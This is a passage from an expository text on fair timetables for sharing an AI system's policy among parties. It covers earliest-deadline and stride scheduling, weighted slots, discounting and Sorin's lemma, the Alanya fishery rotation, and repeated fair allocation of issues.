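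The timetable is P Q P R P Q, repeated. The largest lag is 0.67, inside the bound of 0.75. The only tie is in slot 5, which goes to P in the table. *Fair On-Line Scheduling of a Dynamic Set of Tasks* (Baruah, Gehrke and Plaxton, 1996) applies Tijdeman's method to computer tasks that share a processor, but doesn't round deadlines up to whole slots. Its deadline is t + (1 − ε − lag)/w, where t is the number of slots already filled. Q's deadline in slot 5 is then 5.25 and P's is 5.5, so Q goes first and the timetable becomes P Q P R Q P, with no lag above 0.5. Both timetables stay within the bound. Parties who care about the difference should write the tie-breaking rule into the agreement or settle ties by public draw.

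The candidate test stops a policy from getting more than 1 − ε ahead. A policy can run only if it is due at least ε more than it has had, so running for one slot puts it at most 1 − ε ahead, and its lag then rises until it next runs. There is always at least one candidate, because the amounts in step 1 add up to one slot across all the policies, so the largest is at least 1/m, which is never less than ε.

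The deadlines keep every policy's lag from exceeding 1 − ε. Suppose some policy's lag does exceed 1 − ε at the end of slot t, which means it has missed its deadline. Let s be the last slot in which the algorithm ran a policy whose deadline fell after t. No policy with a deadline up to t can have been a candidate in slot s, or the algorithm would have preferred it, so each of these policies had a lag below ε. Every slot after s, up to and including t, went to this group. For one of them to miss its deadline, the group's shares over those slots would have to add up to more than the number of slots, which is impossible because the shares of all policies add up to one per slot.

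With two policies the procedure is much simpler. The two amounts in step 1 add up to one slot, and the test asks for at least half a slot, so there is exactly one candidate unless the two are level. The designer never needs to work out a deadline. The result is that A's running count is always 0.6t rounded to the nearest whole number:

| Slot | Slots due to A | Policy that runs | A's count | A's lag |
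|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | A | 1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | B | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | A | 2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | B | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | A | 3 | 0 |

B's lag is A's with the sign reversed, so the order A B A B A keeps both policies within 0.5 of a slot of their shares. Repeating this order over ten months puts A in months 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. In the running example, a month of either policy is worth 10 units to its supporter, and neither party is ever more than 4 units short of its share. If six months of A were followed by four of B, party 2 would be up to 24 units short.

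The drawback is more frequent switching. A B A B A changes policy four times in five slots, while the block schedule changes once in ten. If a policy needs an unbroken run, the designer should make each slot as long as that run and apply the algorithm to the longer slots. With two-month slots, A B A B A takes ten months and the largest lag is 0.4 of a slot, or 0.8 of a month. Longer slots let a party fall further behind its agreed share along the way, but by far less than a single block for each party would.

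A party can wait a long time for its first turn even when the lag is small. In a timetable with three policies, one with a share of 1 per cent becomes a candidate only in slot 25, and its first deadline is slot 75. With monthly slots, its supporter could wait six years for a first turn while the lag stayed below 0.75 throughout. A party with such a small share may prefer very short slots, or a payment. Lag also counts early and late slots as equally good, so it doesn't determine the order of turns between impatient parties.

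### Comparison with a fresh draw in every slot

The earlier monthly draws would also give each policy the right expected count at every date. The actual counts would drift from the expected ones, because A's count after n independent draws has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.6 × 0.4).

| Slots so far | Slots due to A | Standard deviation of A's count with fresh draws | Largest lag with A B A B A |
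|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 60 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

The drift from fresh draws shrinks as a fraction of the time elapsed, from 11 per cent of 20 slots to 5 per cent of 100, but the number of slots a party is missing keeps growing. After 100 monthly slots, party 2 would quite often be five months short.

Computer scientists have also compared lotteries with schedules as ways to divide a processor's time among programs entitled to different shares. The operating system allots this time in short slices. In lottery scheduling, each program holds tickets, and the system draws a winning ticket for every slice. Waldspurger and Weihl, who had introduced that method, proposed a replacement without chance in *Stride Scheduling* (1995). Each program gets a stride, which is inversely proportional to its tickets, and a counter that starts at the value of the stride. The system always runs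 the program with the lowest counter, then adds that program's stride to its counter. A program with twice as many tickets as another has half the stride, so it runs twice as often.

In simulations with two programs entitled to slices in the ratio 7 to 3, the error under stride scheduling never exceeded one slice and returned to zero every ten slices. The average error under the lottery grew slowly over the 1,000 slices of the test. In a run of a million slices, the program with the smaller share never waited more than 4 slices for its next turn under stride scheduling, while its longest wait under the lottery was 39. With a ratio of 19 to 1, almost all of the smaller program's waits were exactly 20 slices under stride scheduling, while its waits under the lottery ranged from 1 to 194. A small party therefore has the most to gain from a fixed timetable, because it can't plan around a turn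 that may come in the next slot or 194 slots later.

Waldspurger and Weihl also built the method into the Linux operating system, where programs received processor time within 1 per cent of the intended ratio in every 30-second run. Each slot lasted a tenth of a second, so a run contained about 300 of them. A schedule with monthly slots has far fewer chances to correct small errors, so its designer should look at the largest lag, measured in slots, instead of the percentage.

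Stride scheduling resembles the earliest-deadline algorithm, but its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees only that the slices received by any two programs are within one slice of the right split between those two. With shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for P, Q and R, it produces P Q P P Q R, which puts P a whole slot ahead of its share after slot 4. Tijdeman's candidate test would have excluded P from slot 4.

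The gap becomes serious when the shares are very uneven. Waldspurger and Weihl give the example of 101 programs, one with 100 tickets and the others with one each. Stride scheduling runs the large program for 100 slices in a row before any other program gets one. The large program should have had 50 slices by then, so it is 50 ahead. The pairwise promise still holds because each small program is missing only half a slice, but together the hundred small programs are missing 50. If the slots were days and the large program were a company that shares an AI system with a hundred small user groups, the company would have the system to itself for more than three months.

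Their remedy, hierarchical stride scheduling, arranges the programs as the leaves of a binary tree. For each slice, the system starts at the root and uses the stride rule to choose between the two branches, repeating this at each level until it reaches a single program. Each choice can add at most one slice of error, so the total error is at most the height of the tree, which is seven for 101 programs if the tree is balanced. In simulations, the largest error was 4.5 slices. In a smaller test, with one program holding seven tickets and seven programs holding one each, the hierarchical version reduced the largest error from 4 slices to 1.5. In his thesis of the same year, *Lottery and Stride Scheduling*, Waldspurger (1995) claims only that the hierarchical version makes waiting times steadier for some workloads.

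Tijdeman's algorithm would keep each of the 101 programs within 0.995 of a slice of its exact share. A spreadsheet can do the calculation for a timetable with known shares and a few dozen or a few hundred slots, so there is little reason to accept a weaker guarantee. The stride method still has a useful way to handle interruptions. If a program uses only part of its slice, the system adds only that fraction of its stride to the counter, and the program's next turn comes sooner. Parties to an AI schedule could copy this by counting only half a slot against policy B when an outage cuts its month in half.

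### Slots of unequal importance

The algorithm so far gives every slot the same weight, so it can't account for a month when the stakes are unusually high, as in the epidemic from the earlier checklist.

Liu and Reis solve a version of the problem in which each slot has its own weight. A policy's lag is now the weight it is due by a given date minus the weight of the slots it has had. They prove that a timetable can always keep the lag of each of m policies within

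(1 − 1/(2m − 2)) × the weight of the heaviest slot.

The earlier proofs don't apply to this case, because they rely on each slot adding exactly one to some policy's count, but the algorithm needs only small changes. Weights are scaled so that the heaviest slot weighs 1. A policy is a candidate if the weight it is due by the end of the current slot exceeds the weight it has had by at least ε or 1/m of the current slot's weight, whichever is smaller. Its deadline is the first slot by whose end this gap would reach 1 − ε if the policy got no more weight. As before, the candidate with the earliest deadline runs.

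Suppose the running example covers ten months, and the parties agree that month 6 counts five times as much as any other because an epidemic is likely then. The ten months have a total weight of 14, of which A is due 8.4 and B is due 5.6. The unweighted timetable gives A months 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, which have a combined weight of 10, or 71 per cent of the total. B's four months have a weight of only 4, so Party 2 gets less than its agreed share even though it gets the agreed number of months.

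The weighted algorithm makes the same choices for the first five months, A B A B A. By the end of month 6, A is due 6 and has had 3, while B is due 4 and has had 2. To be a candidate for a month that weighs 5, a policy must be owed at least 2.5, so only A qualifies and A runs. It is now 2 units ahead, and B runs in every one of the four remaining months:

A B A B A **A** B B B B

A ends with four months and a total weight of 8, and B ends with six months and a total weight of 6. The largest lag is 2 units, after month 6, which is within the bound of 2.5. A finishes 0.4 units short, and the parties can carry that shortfall over into the next period.

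A lag of 2 units is five times the worst lag in the unweighted example, and it comes entirely from the heavy month. If the policies can work in shorter runs, the designer should divide that month into five slots of about six days, each with a weight of 1, which brings the bound back down to 0.5. The order within the month is then A B A B A, and both parties have a say in the response to the epidemic. If the month can't be divided, party 2 has to wait four months to be compensated for a loss that occurred in one, and it may reasonably ask for some security in the meantime.

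The weights must be the same for every party. If party 1 cares most about month 6 and party 2 about month 9, a single set of weights can't describe them both. Liu and Reis conjecture but don't prove that, even when weights differ, some timetable would keep every policy's lag, measured with its own weights, within the largest weight that anyone assigns to any slot. A party that expects its policy to run in a given month also gains by calling that month unimportant, because the month then counts less against its share. The parties should therefore fix the weights before anyone computes the timetable.

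### Stretches in the middle of the timetable

Tijdeman's bound applies only to periods that begin on the start date. The lag over a period that begins later is the difference between two lags measured from the start date, so it can be up to twice the bound.

Angel and colleagues had conjectured that a timetable could keep every policy within one slot of its share over every stretch. Liu and Reis disproved this with three policies whose shares are 0.01, 0.48 and 0.51. They used an optimization program to search all timetables of 100 slots, and even the best one contained a stretch over which some policy was 1.32 slots away from its share. The 0.01 share causes this, because the other two policies could alternate almost perfectly if the timetable didn't have to give the first policy a slot somewhere.

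Schedules work better with two policies. In the repeating pattern A B A B A, the number of A slots in any two stretches of the same length differs by at most one. A gets two slots in a row where one cycle meets the next, which is 0.8 of a slot more than its share of those two months.

An agreement should therefore name the date from which everyone counts. A new minister who counts only from taking office might find their region's policy 1.3 slots short and wrongly conclude that somebody has broken the agreement. A party that is ahead can also propose to "start afresh", which would wipe out what it owes. Resetting the count is harmless only on a date when every lag is zero, such as the end of a complete cycle.

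### Shares and parties that change

The designer has to know the future shares to work out a deadline. That is easy when the shares are constant, but parties may prefer to tie them to something that varies, such as each region's number of users that month.

When each slot's shares become known only as the slot begins, the natural rule is greedy: run whichever policy would otherwise have the largest lag. Coppersmith, Nowicki and colleagues (2005), in *The Optimality of the On-Line Greedy Algorithm*, showed that no other rule without foresight has a better worst case. According to Liu and Reis, the greedy rule's worst lag for m policies is

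1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which grows roughly like the logarithm of m. A short story shows where the sum comes from. Three policies start with equal shares of 1/3, and one of them, say R, runs. In the next slot R's share drops to zero and the other two have 1/2 each. Both are now due 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 of a slot, and only one of them can run. With more policies, the same thing happens again and again, as each policy that has just had its turn drops out and leaves the rest to compete for too few slots.

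| Number of policies | Largest lag, future shares known | Largest lag, future shares unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.19 |

Most bargains involve only two or three policies, and with so few, not knowing the future shares adds almost no lag. Even with a hundred policies, the lag doesn't grow with time, which makes the greedy rule much safer than repeated draws. The worst case also assumes that the shares respond to each choice in the most harmful way possible, which is unlikely with regional populations. Parties who want the tighter bound can allow shares to change only at the end of a complete cycle.

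Parties may also join or leave. Baruah and colleagues show that a version of Tijdeman's algorithm still keeps every lag below one slot, without knowing in advance who will join or leave, as long as no party leaves while it is ahead. In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, ten parties have equal shares. After eight slots, eight parties have had one turn each, and the other two each have a lag of 0.8. If the eight leave while ahead, each of the remaining two is due half of the next slot, which brings both lags to 1.3. Only one of them can get that slot, so the other is left 1.3 slots behind.

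The fix is to keep counting a departing party's share, without giving it any more slots, until its lag rises to zero. In the example, each of the eight is 0.2 of a slot ahead, so its share still counts for two more slots. The two waiting parties get those slots, and then everyone is even. The parties can write this into a contract as a rule that a party which has had more than its due gives up its share only after the others have caught up.

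### Decisions that involve only some of the parties

In Tijdeman's problem, any policy can run in any slot. A system that settles disputes as they arise may be more constrained, because a dispute between two regional governments can't be resolved in favor of a third. The closest mathematical model is the carpooling problem, in which people share rides in changing pairs and one person in each pair has to drive. For disputes, the aim is to keep each party's wins close to its losses without knowing which pair will come next.

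The greedy rule favors the party with the lower balance (wins minus losses). Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Cube-Root Phenomenon in Online Carpooling* that after T decisions no balance exceeds about four times the cube root of T, and that no balance ever exceeds the number of parties. With 12 parties and 1,000 decisions, the cube-root limit is about 40, so the lower limit of 12 applies. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic rule can improve on these limits by more than a constant factor, because an opponent can keep raising disputes between two parties with equal balances, and any decision then pushes one balance up and the other down.

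Their proof tracks the sum of the squared balances. The greedy rule lets this sum rise by at most 2 per decision, so it never exceeds 2T. They then show that a party can reach a large balance D only if, at some earlier time, a number of parties roughly proportional to D had balances that were also roughly proportional to D. The sum of squares at that time was therefore on the order of D³. Since it can't exceed 2T, D is at most on the order of the cube root of T.

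Randomness can help here, unlike in the rest of the timetable problem. If the order of disputes is fixed in advance, an opponent who can't see the random choices doesn't know which parties are level. Lei (2026), in *Online carpooling against an oblivious adversary*, proves that a randomized rule keeps all balances, with high probability, within a constant times the cube root of the logarithm of T. For now the result is mainly of theoretical interest. The stated bound is never below 300, so it improves on the greedy guarantee only with more than 300 parties and more than about 420,000 decisions, and Lei doesn't know whether a computer can carry out the rule in a reasonable time. The greedy rule is a better choice for a designer with a dozen parties, and it needs only a public tally of wins and losses. Neither rule considers how much each dispute matters to the two sides, which changes the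 problem when preferences vary from round to round.

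## Discounting and the order of turns

Parties often prefer to have their turns early, and lag doesn't measure this preference. A region may need well-placed medical staff more this winter than next, and any party may doubt that the agreement will last. The discount factor δ measures the preference as today's value of one unit of benefit received a slot later. A party that is otherwise patient, but sees a 10 per cent chance in every slot that the agreement will end before the next one, should use δ = 0.9.

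### How much the order matters

With δ = 0.9, the five slots of a cycle count for 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, which add up to 4.095. Policy A's weight is the sum for its own slots divided by that total, and it stays the same if the parties repeat the cycle forever.

| Order of the cycle | A's weight with δ = 0.9 | A's weight with δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A B A B A | 0.602 | 0.600 |
| A A A B B | 0.662 | 0.606 |
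| B B A A A | 0.536 | 0.594 |

A has three of the five slots in every row. In the running example, party 1's average payoff is ten times A's weight, so with δ = 0.9, changing only the order can raise it from 5.4 to 6.6.

A discount factor of 0.9 is steep if the slots are months, because a benefit a year away counts for only 28 per cent of its value. At 0.99 the order makes almost no difference, and the designer can choose it for other reasons, such as how often the system has to switch. The parties should therefore estimate the discount factor before they argue about the order.

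### A timetable that delivers the shares exactly

When δ = 0.9, none of the five-slot orders gives A a weight of exactly 0.6 (A B A B A comes closest), but a sequence that never repeats can. This result comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Proofs in that field often let the players base their actions on a public lottery. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) showed how to do without one in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, and they credit the first step to a 1986 paper by Sylvain Sorin.

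Sorin's lemma applies when all parties have the same discount factor, δ, and choose among m options. If δ is at least 1 − 1/m, every point in the convex hull of the options' payoffs can be achieved exactly as the discounted average of a fixed sequence of options. With two policies, δ must be at least 0.5, and with three, at least about 0.67.

The algorithm behind the lemma keeps a running account for each policy, which starts at the policy's share. The first slot has a weight of 1 − δ, and each later slot has δ times the weight of the one before, so that all the slots together weigh 1. In every slot, the designer runs the policy with the largest unmet share and then subtracts the slot's weight from that policy's account. For the running example with δ = 0.9, the calculation begins like this:

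| Slot | Weight of the slot | A's unmet share | B's unmet share | Policy that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.400 | A |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.500 | 0.400 | A |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.410 | 0.400 | A |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.329 | 0.400 | B |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.329 | 0.327 | A |
| 6 | 0.059 | 0.263 | 0.327 | B |
| 7 | 0.053 | 0.263 | 0.268 | B |
| 8 | 0.048 | 0.263 | 0.215 | A |

The method works because the unmet shares always add up to the weight of all the slots still to come. The next slot makes up a fraction 1 − δ of that remaining weight, and the largest of m unmet shares makes up at least 1/m of it. So if 1 − δ is no more than 1/m, the policy with the largest unmet share can run in the next slot without exceeding its share. The unmet shares never drop below zero and their total shrinks towards zero, so each policy ends up with exactly what it was due.

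Parties need not be very patient even when the list of policies is long. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, point out that m can be the number of parties plus one if that is smaller than the number of options. A discount factor of 2/3 is therefore always enough for two parties. If their bargain is efficient, 1/2 is enough, because an efficient bargain between two parties mixes at most two policies.

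The sequence has a feature that could surprise an auditor. A runs in six of the first ten slots, but in only 11 of the first 20 and 16 of the first 30, and from then on it gets about half. Once the two unmet shares are level, the algorithm keeps them level, so it divides the rest of the future about equally. Party 1 receives the whole benefit of its larger share in the first few slots. After slot 3, the remaining timetable is worth an average of only 4.5 to it, though still more than its fallback of 2. (Fudenberg and Maskin's second lemma, which matters when parties might walk away, supplies sequences whose remaining value stays close to the agreed payoffs throughout.)

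This also makes the sequence sensitive to the discount factor used to compute it. If party 1's true discount factor were 0.99, it would value this timetable at little more than 5, not 6. Repeating A B A B A instead gives party 1 6.02 if δ is 0.9 and 6.00 if it is 0.99. The simple cycle is the better choice unless the parties are sure of their discount factor and need an exact result.

### Slots that are too long

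The algorithm fails when parties are too impatient. Suppose δ is 0.3. The first slot then has a weight of 0.7, and all the later slots together have 0.3. A's total weight is at least 0.7 if A runs first and at most 0.3 if B does, so no sequence can give A a total weight of 0.6. Fudenberg and Maskin note that when δ is close to zero, the payoffs of any sequence are roughly those of its first slot, so a lottery can reach many bargains that a sequence can't.

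The designer can often fix this by shortening the slots. Halving each slot raises the discount factor from 0.3 to its square root, about 0.55, which is enough for two policies. The parties are as impatient as before, but each decision now determines less of what they care about. If a policy must run without interruption for longer than the shorter slot, the designer can't use this fix, and the parties may have to keep the lottery.

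### Parties with different discount factors

An elected government facing a vote next spring may discount the future far more heavily than a company does. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, studied two players who discount at different rates. When both discount at the same rate, the payoffs they can reach by repeating a game are the convex hull of the payoffs from playing it once. When their rates differ, they can usually reach payoffs outside that hull, because they can trade benefits across time.

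Suppose party 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and party 2 has one of 0.7. Repeating A B A B A gives them 6.0 and 3.8, so party 2 gets less than the lottery's 4 because it has to wait for its turns. If B instead runs in the first two slots and A in every slot after that, party 2 gets 10 × (1 − 0.7²) = 5.1 and party 1 gets 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Both do better than the lottery's 6 and 4, and their payoffs add up to 13.2, while no lottery over the two policies gives a total above 10. The order matters, because two slots of A followed by B forever would give the parties 1.9 and 4.9, which is less than each would get from a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A.

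The trade works because the first two slots make up half of what party 2 cares about but only a fifth of what party 1 cares about. The gains grow with the difference in patience. If the discount factors were 0.99 and 0.5, running B for five slots and then A forever would give party 1 about 9.5 and party 2 about 9.7. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove more generally that two parties can both come as close as they like to the best payoff each could have had alone, provided that both are patient, one is sufficiently more patient than the other, and the payoffs of the available options don't all lie on one line.

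These figures assume the agreement lasts forever. If it lasts ten months, with B in the first two and A in the other eight, the parties get 7.1 and 5.2, which is still better for both than the lottery. Chen and Fujishige (2013), in *On the feasible payoff set of two-player repeated games with unequal discounting*, show that for two players the set of reachable payoffs generally grows as the horizon gets longer, because there is more time over which to trade.

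People seem to find such trades without much help. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2024), pairs of players repeated a game in which they had to coordinate on who got the higher payoff. Even a small difference in discount factors significantly reduced failures to coordinate, because it made one order obvious, with the more impatient player getting the higher payoff first. When the difference was large, many pairs gave the higher payoff to the impatient player for an initial phase and to the patient player afterwards.

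A party also has little reason to pretend to be impatient when going first means giving up later slots. If party 2's true discount factor were 0.9, the deal with two slots of B would be worth only 1.9 to it.

The designer should still be cautious about this kind of deal, because party 2 never gets another turn after the second slot and so has no reason to keep cooperating. Lehrer and Pauzner show that many such trades can't last without outside enforcement, however patient the players are. It also matters whose impatience the discount factor measures. A minister who expects to leave office soon may trade ten years of a region's turns for two good months, and the people who live there may not agree.

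### Compromises that no timetable reaches

Different discount factors add some possibilities and remove others. Sorin's lemma fails whenever the discount factors differ, and Dasgupta and Ghosh give an example that uses A, B and a third option worth nothing to either party. Suppose party 1's discount factor is 0.9, party 2's is 0.5, and they agree on payoffs of 9.3 and 0.65. A lottery with a 93 per cent chance of A and a 7 per cent chance of B would give them 9.3 and 0.7. In a timetable, losing even the fourth slot would reduce party 1's payoff by 0.73, to below 9.3, so A must run in all of the first four slots. The remaining slots are then worth at most 10 × 0.5⁴ = 0.625 to party 2, just short of the agreed 0.65.

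Party 2 loses very little here, and this argument rules out only compromises close to party 1's best outcome, which lie closer to it the more patient party 1 is. Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that the parties can reach any given compromise strictly inside the convex hull once they are all patient enough, even if their discount factors differ. This result again requires that the options' payoffs don't all lie on one line.

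With only A and B on the list, the payoffs do lie on one line, and the problem is more serious. In *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, Salonen and Vartiainen (2008) study this case as the repeated award of an indivisible prize to a patient or an impatient player. They show that the set of reachable payoffs can be totally disconnected, meaning that it contains no unbroken stretch. This happens, for example, when the patient player's discount factor is 0.7 and the impatient player's is 0.55.

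The reason is clearest when the impatient player's discount factor is exactly 0.5, so that the first prize is worth as much to it as all the later ones together. Timetables that give it the first prize are worth at least half of the total to it, and the others are worth at most half. The payoffs from the two groups could meet only where the impatient player gets exactly half, either from the first prize alone or from everything except the first. The patient player's payoff is very different in those two cases, so the groups don't touch. Each group splits again in the same way over the second prize, and the splitting continues without end.

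Salonen and Vartiainen also prove that when the discount factors differ and the patient player's is at least 0.5, the efficient frontier is discontinuous everywhere. A small concession to the patient player can therefore greatly reduce the impatient player's payoff. For example, with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.55 and a prize worth 10, giving the impatient player the first slot and the patient player all the rest yields 4.5 for the impatient player and 7 for the patient one. If the patient player holds out for 7.1, it must get the first slot too, because all the later slots together are worth exactly 7 to it. The best timetable that meets this demand gives the impatient player at most 2.9, a loss of at least 1.6 in exchange for the patient player's gain of 0.1.

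A little randomness solves this. If the parties draw lots for the first slot only and give the patient player a one-in-thirty chance of getting it, the expected payoffs are 7.1 and 4.35. Shorter slots should also help, because each one carries less weight. Salonen and Vartiainen leave open whether the reachable set is disconnected when the discount factors are high or close together, which is likely in most agreements with monthly slots. A designer should therefore compute what nearby timetables are worth to each party before promising anyone a precise payoff.

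### Who goes first

Parties that are about equally patient will usually all want to go first. If two parties with equal shares alternate, the one that starts gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total, which is 52.6 per cent when δ is 0.9.

Shorter slots reduce the first party's advantage. Halving the slots lowers that party's share to 51.3 per cent, and cutting them to a tenth of their length lowers it to 50.3 per cent. The parties don't need to agree on a discount factor, but the system switches policy more often.

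The parties can also change the order of turns. With equal shares and δ = 0.9, the algorithm for Sorin's lemma produces a sequence that begins A B B A B A A B, so the party that goes second in the first pair of slots goes first in the second pair. Over these eight slots, the weights are 0.5006 for A and 0.4994 for B. The designer can repeat this pattern and ignore A's small remaining advantage.

Another option is to compensate the later party with an extra slot. If A and B alternate with δ = 0.9, party 2 is about even once it takes over slot 13 from A, which leaves A with a weight of 0.498. Timing matters because the compensation owed grows by 11 per cent with each slot. Taking over slot 3 would give party 2 far too much, and taking over slot 31 would hardly help it. The size of the compensation also depends on δ, so the party that goes second has a reason to exaggerate its impatience.

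The parties can avoid arguments about δ by writing down a cycle, drawing lots once for the starting point, and following the fixed rotation from there. In the running example, the draw picks one of the five slots of A B A B A with equal probability. Three of the five starting points give any particular turn to A, so A's expected weight is exactly 0.6 for every discount factor, even if the parties discount differently or disagree about the right value.

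Chance then has little effect on the outcome. With δ = 0.9, party 1 gets 5.6 from the worst starting point (B A B A A) and 6.4 from the best (A A B A B), whereas a single draw would give it either 10 or nothing.

If the parties differ widely in patience, drawing lots for the order of turns may put the patient party first and waste a gain that both could have had. Such parties should negotiate over the order instead.

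### The Alanya fishery

A fishing community in Turkey used a draw followed by rotation for many years. Fikret Berkes documented the practice in *Local Level Management and the Commons Problem* (1986), and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later made it well known. The details here come from SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), a case summary based on the original study.

Alanya lies on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, where migrating fish pass along a narrow shelf and some fishing sites are much better than others. From 1960 onwards, a growing number of boats crowded the best sites and set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's catch. Over about 15 years, the fishers worked out a system to end the conflict. Every September they met in a coffee house and listed everyone who wanted to take part, along with the named sites, which were far enough apart that the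 nets didn't interfere. Then they drew lots for starting positions. From September to January, each boat moved one site east every day. When the fish turned back in January, the boats moved one site west each day instead.

Boats usually slightly outnumbered sites, by 37 to 34 in 1983 and 40 to 37 in 1985. The surplus boats drew blanks and rotated in later, and their crews used the free days to rest, mend nets or fish with longlines. If the blanks counted as places in the rotation, a full round in 1983 would have taken 37 days, and each boat would have worked every site about three times before the January reversal. A bad draw in September therefore did a fisher little harm over the season.

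Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, analyzes why such systems last. In the fisheries he compares, the best site yields more than twice as much as the worst, so a fisher stuck with a poor site all season would be tempted to cheat. Rotation removes most of the temptation by evening out the catches. It also makes cheating riskier, because someone who stays at a good site takes it from a different neighbor every day, and that neighbor notices at once. The fishers left a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local police, but in practice they enforced it themselves through social pressure and sometimes threats of violence.

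Fishers can rotate among sites only if they can move their gear. Kaivanto finds similar rotations among shrimp fishers in southern India and Sri Lanka, who also use portable nets. Cod fishers in Newfoundland and eel fishers in the French Mediterranean, who use traps, drew lots every year for sites that they kept for the season. The law backed both of those lottery systems. An AI system that can switch policies easily is more like a portable net. If every switch requires months of retraining or new staff procedures, the system is more like a trap, and its parties will need longer slots and a firmer contract.

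Kaivanto states two conditions for rotation to even out the catches. The fishers must be equally skilled and maintain their gear equally well, and no site's yield may change so much during the season that it matters who was there at the time. The second condition is more likely to fail for an AI schedule, since a rotation settled in September can give one party the month of the epidemic. Alanya's slots were only a day long and the fishers drew again every year, so bad luck in one season didn't carry over to the next. Parties with monthly slots have fewer turns over which luck can even out, and more reason to weight the important months before they draw.

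## Quotas when issues and preferences change from round to round

A timetable gives one party the whole system for a slot, including parts of its behavior that the party cares little about. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the waste this can cause, with two parties, two items and four rounds. The items could be how much medical advice a shared assistant gives and how it handles political topics, with both questions settled again every month. Settling the medical question for a month is worth 4 to party 1 and 3 to party 2. Settling the political question is worth 5 to party 1 and 9 to party 2. A party gets nothing from a question that the other settles.

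If each party runs its own policy for two of the four months, party 1 gets 18 and party 2 gets 24. If party 2 then gives up both of its turns at the medical question in return for one extra turn at the political question, it loses 6 and gains 9, while party 1 gains 8 and loses 5. This raises party 1's total to 21 and party 2's to 27.

Both parties care more about the political question, so a designer who asked each party only for its top priority would miss this trade. The trade works because the political question is worth three times as much as the medical one to party 2, but only 1.25 times as much to party 1.

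The trade also needs a new policy, because in three of the four months the assistant has to combine party 1's medical behavior with party 2's political behavior, a combination that was not on the original list. Someone has to check it for safety, as they checked the original policies. Each answer must also keep its value when the other party settles the other question. The delivery system described earlier would not meet this condition, because mixing the two parties' turns sent trips to places that neither wanted.

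### Fairness in each round and over the whole run

Igarashi and colleagues assume that the same items return in every round and that each party's values stay the same. They judge fairness either per round or overall, meaning across everything a party has received by the end. The trade above is envy-free overall, because party 1 values its own turns at 21 and party 2's at 15, while party 2 values its own at 27 and party 1's at 21. It is not envy-free per round, because in one of the four months party 1 settles both questions and party 2 settles neither.

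Overall fairness is easy when the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of parties. The parties can divide the questions however they like in the first round and then pass their sets around in a circle, so everyone gets the same turns. With other numbers of rounds, it may be impossible to give every party even an equal share of the value. If three parties have four rounds and one question matters far more than the rest, some party settles that question only once, and extra turns on the other questions can't make up for it.

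With two parties and an even number of rounds, some sequence is always both envy-free and efficient overall, but with more parties there may be none. Suppose three parties have two questions to settle in each of three rounds. Parties 1 and 2 value the first question at 1 and the second at 2, and party 3 values both at 1. To avoid envy, each party must settle each question once, which gives them 3, 3 and 2. If party 1 swapped its turn at the first question for party 3's turn at the second, party 1 would get 4 and nobody would lose anything, but party 2 would envy party 1.

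If the parties require only that each gets at least an equal share of its own total value, an efficient schedule always exists when the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of parties. The proof starts from the rotation and repeatedly makes changes that help at least one party without hurting any other.

The same argument applies to unequal shares if the designer starts from a fixed-share timetable. With the values in the first example and five months divided three to two, the timetable gives the parties 27 and 24, and the same trade raises both totals by 3. Each party is guaranteed at least its total under the timetable, and the parties can trade to improve on it.

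A standard integer program can find the trades. It chooses how many times each party settles each question, and these counts become the parties' quotas. The program maximizes the total value, but the counts for each question must add up to the number of rounds, and every party must get at least its minimum. Adding up values still favors a party that states them on a larger scale, but that party can't push anyone below their minimum.

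Per-round fairness can conflict with efficiency even for two parties. Suppose the same two questions come up in each of four rounds, and party 1 values them at 1 and 3 while party 2 values them at 1 and 2. Envy-freeness up to one good in every round requires each party to settle one question per round. To avoid envy overall as well, each must settle each question twice, for totals of 8 and 6. If party 1 instead settled only the second question in three rounds and nothing in the fourth, and party 2 settled the rest, the totals would be 9 and 6. Party 1 would prefer this, but the per-round rule forbids it because party 1 settles nothing in the fourth round.

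For questions that every party wants to settle, Igarashi and colleagues prove these guarantees:

| Parties | Rounds | Guarantee over the whole run | Guarantee in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Envy-free and efficient | Envy-free up to one good |
| 2 | Any even number | Envy-free and efficient | Any envy ends if one question changes hands |
| 2 | Any even number | Envy-free | Envy-free up to one good |
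| 3 or more | A multiple of the number of parties | Equal share of value, and efficient | None |
| Any number | Chosen to suit the parties' values | Envy-free and efficient | Equal share of value, up to one good |

For the last result, Igarashi and colleagues construct a lottery over ways of dividing the questions, with probabilities that are fractions with a common denominator. They then use each division in as many rounds as the numerator of its probability, much as the running example turned 0.6 into six months out of ten. The method can require a long agreement, since a probability of 0.37 takes a hundred rounds. It doesn't fix the order of the rounds, so the designer can set it with the earliest-deadline algorithm.

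### Assignments that stay fair after every round

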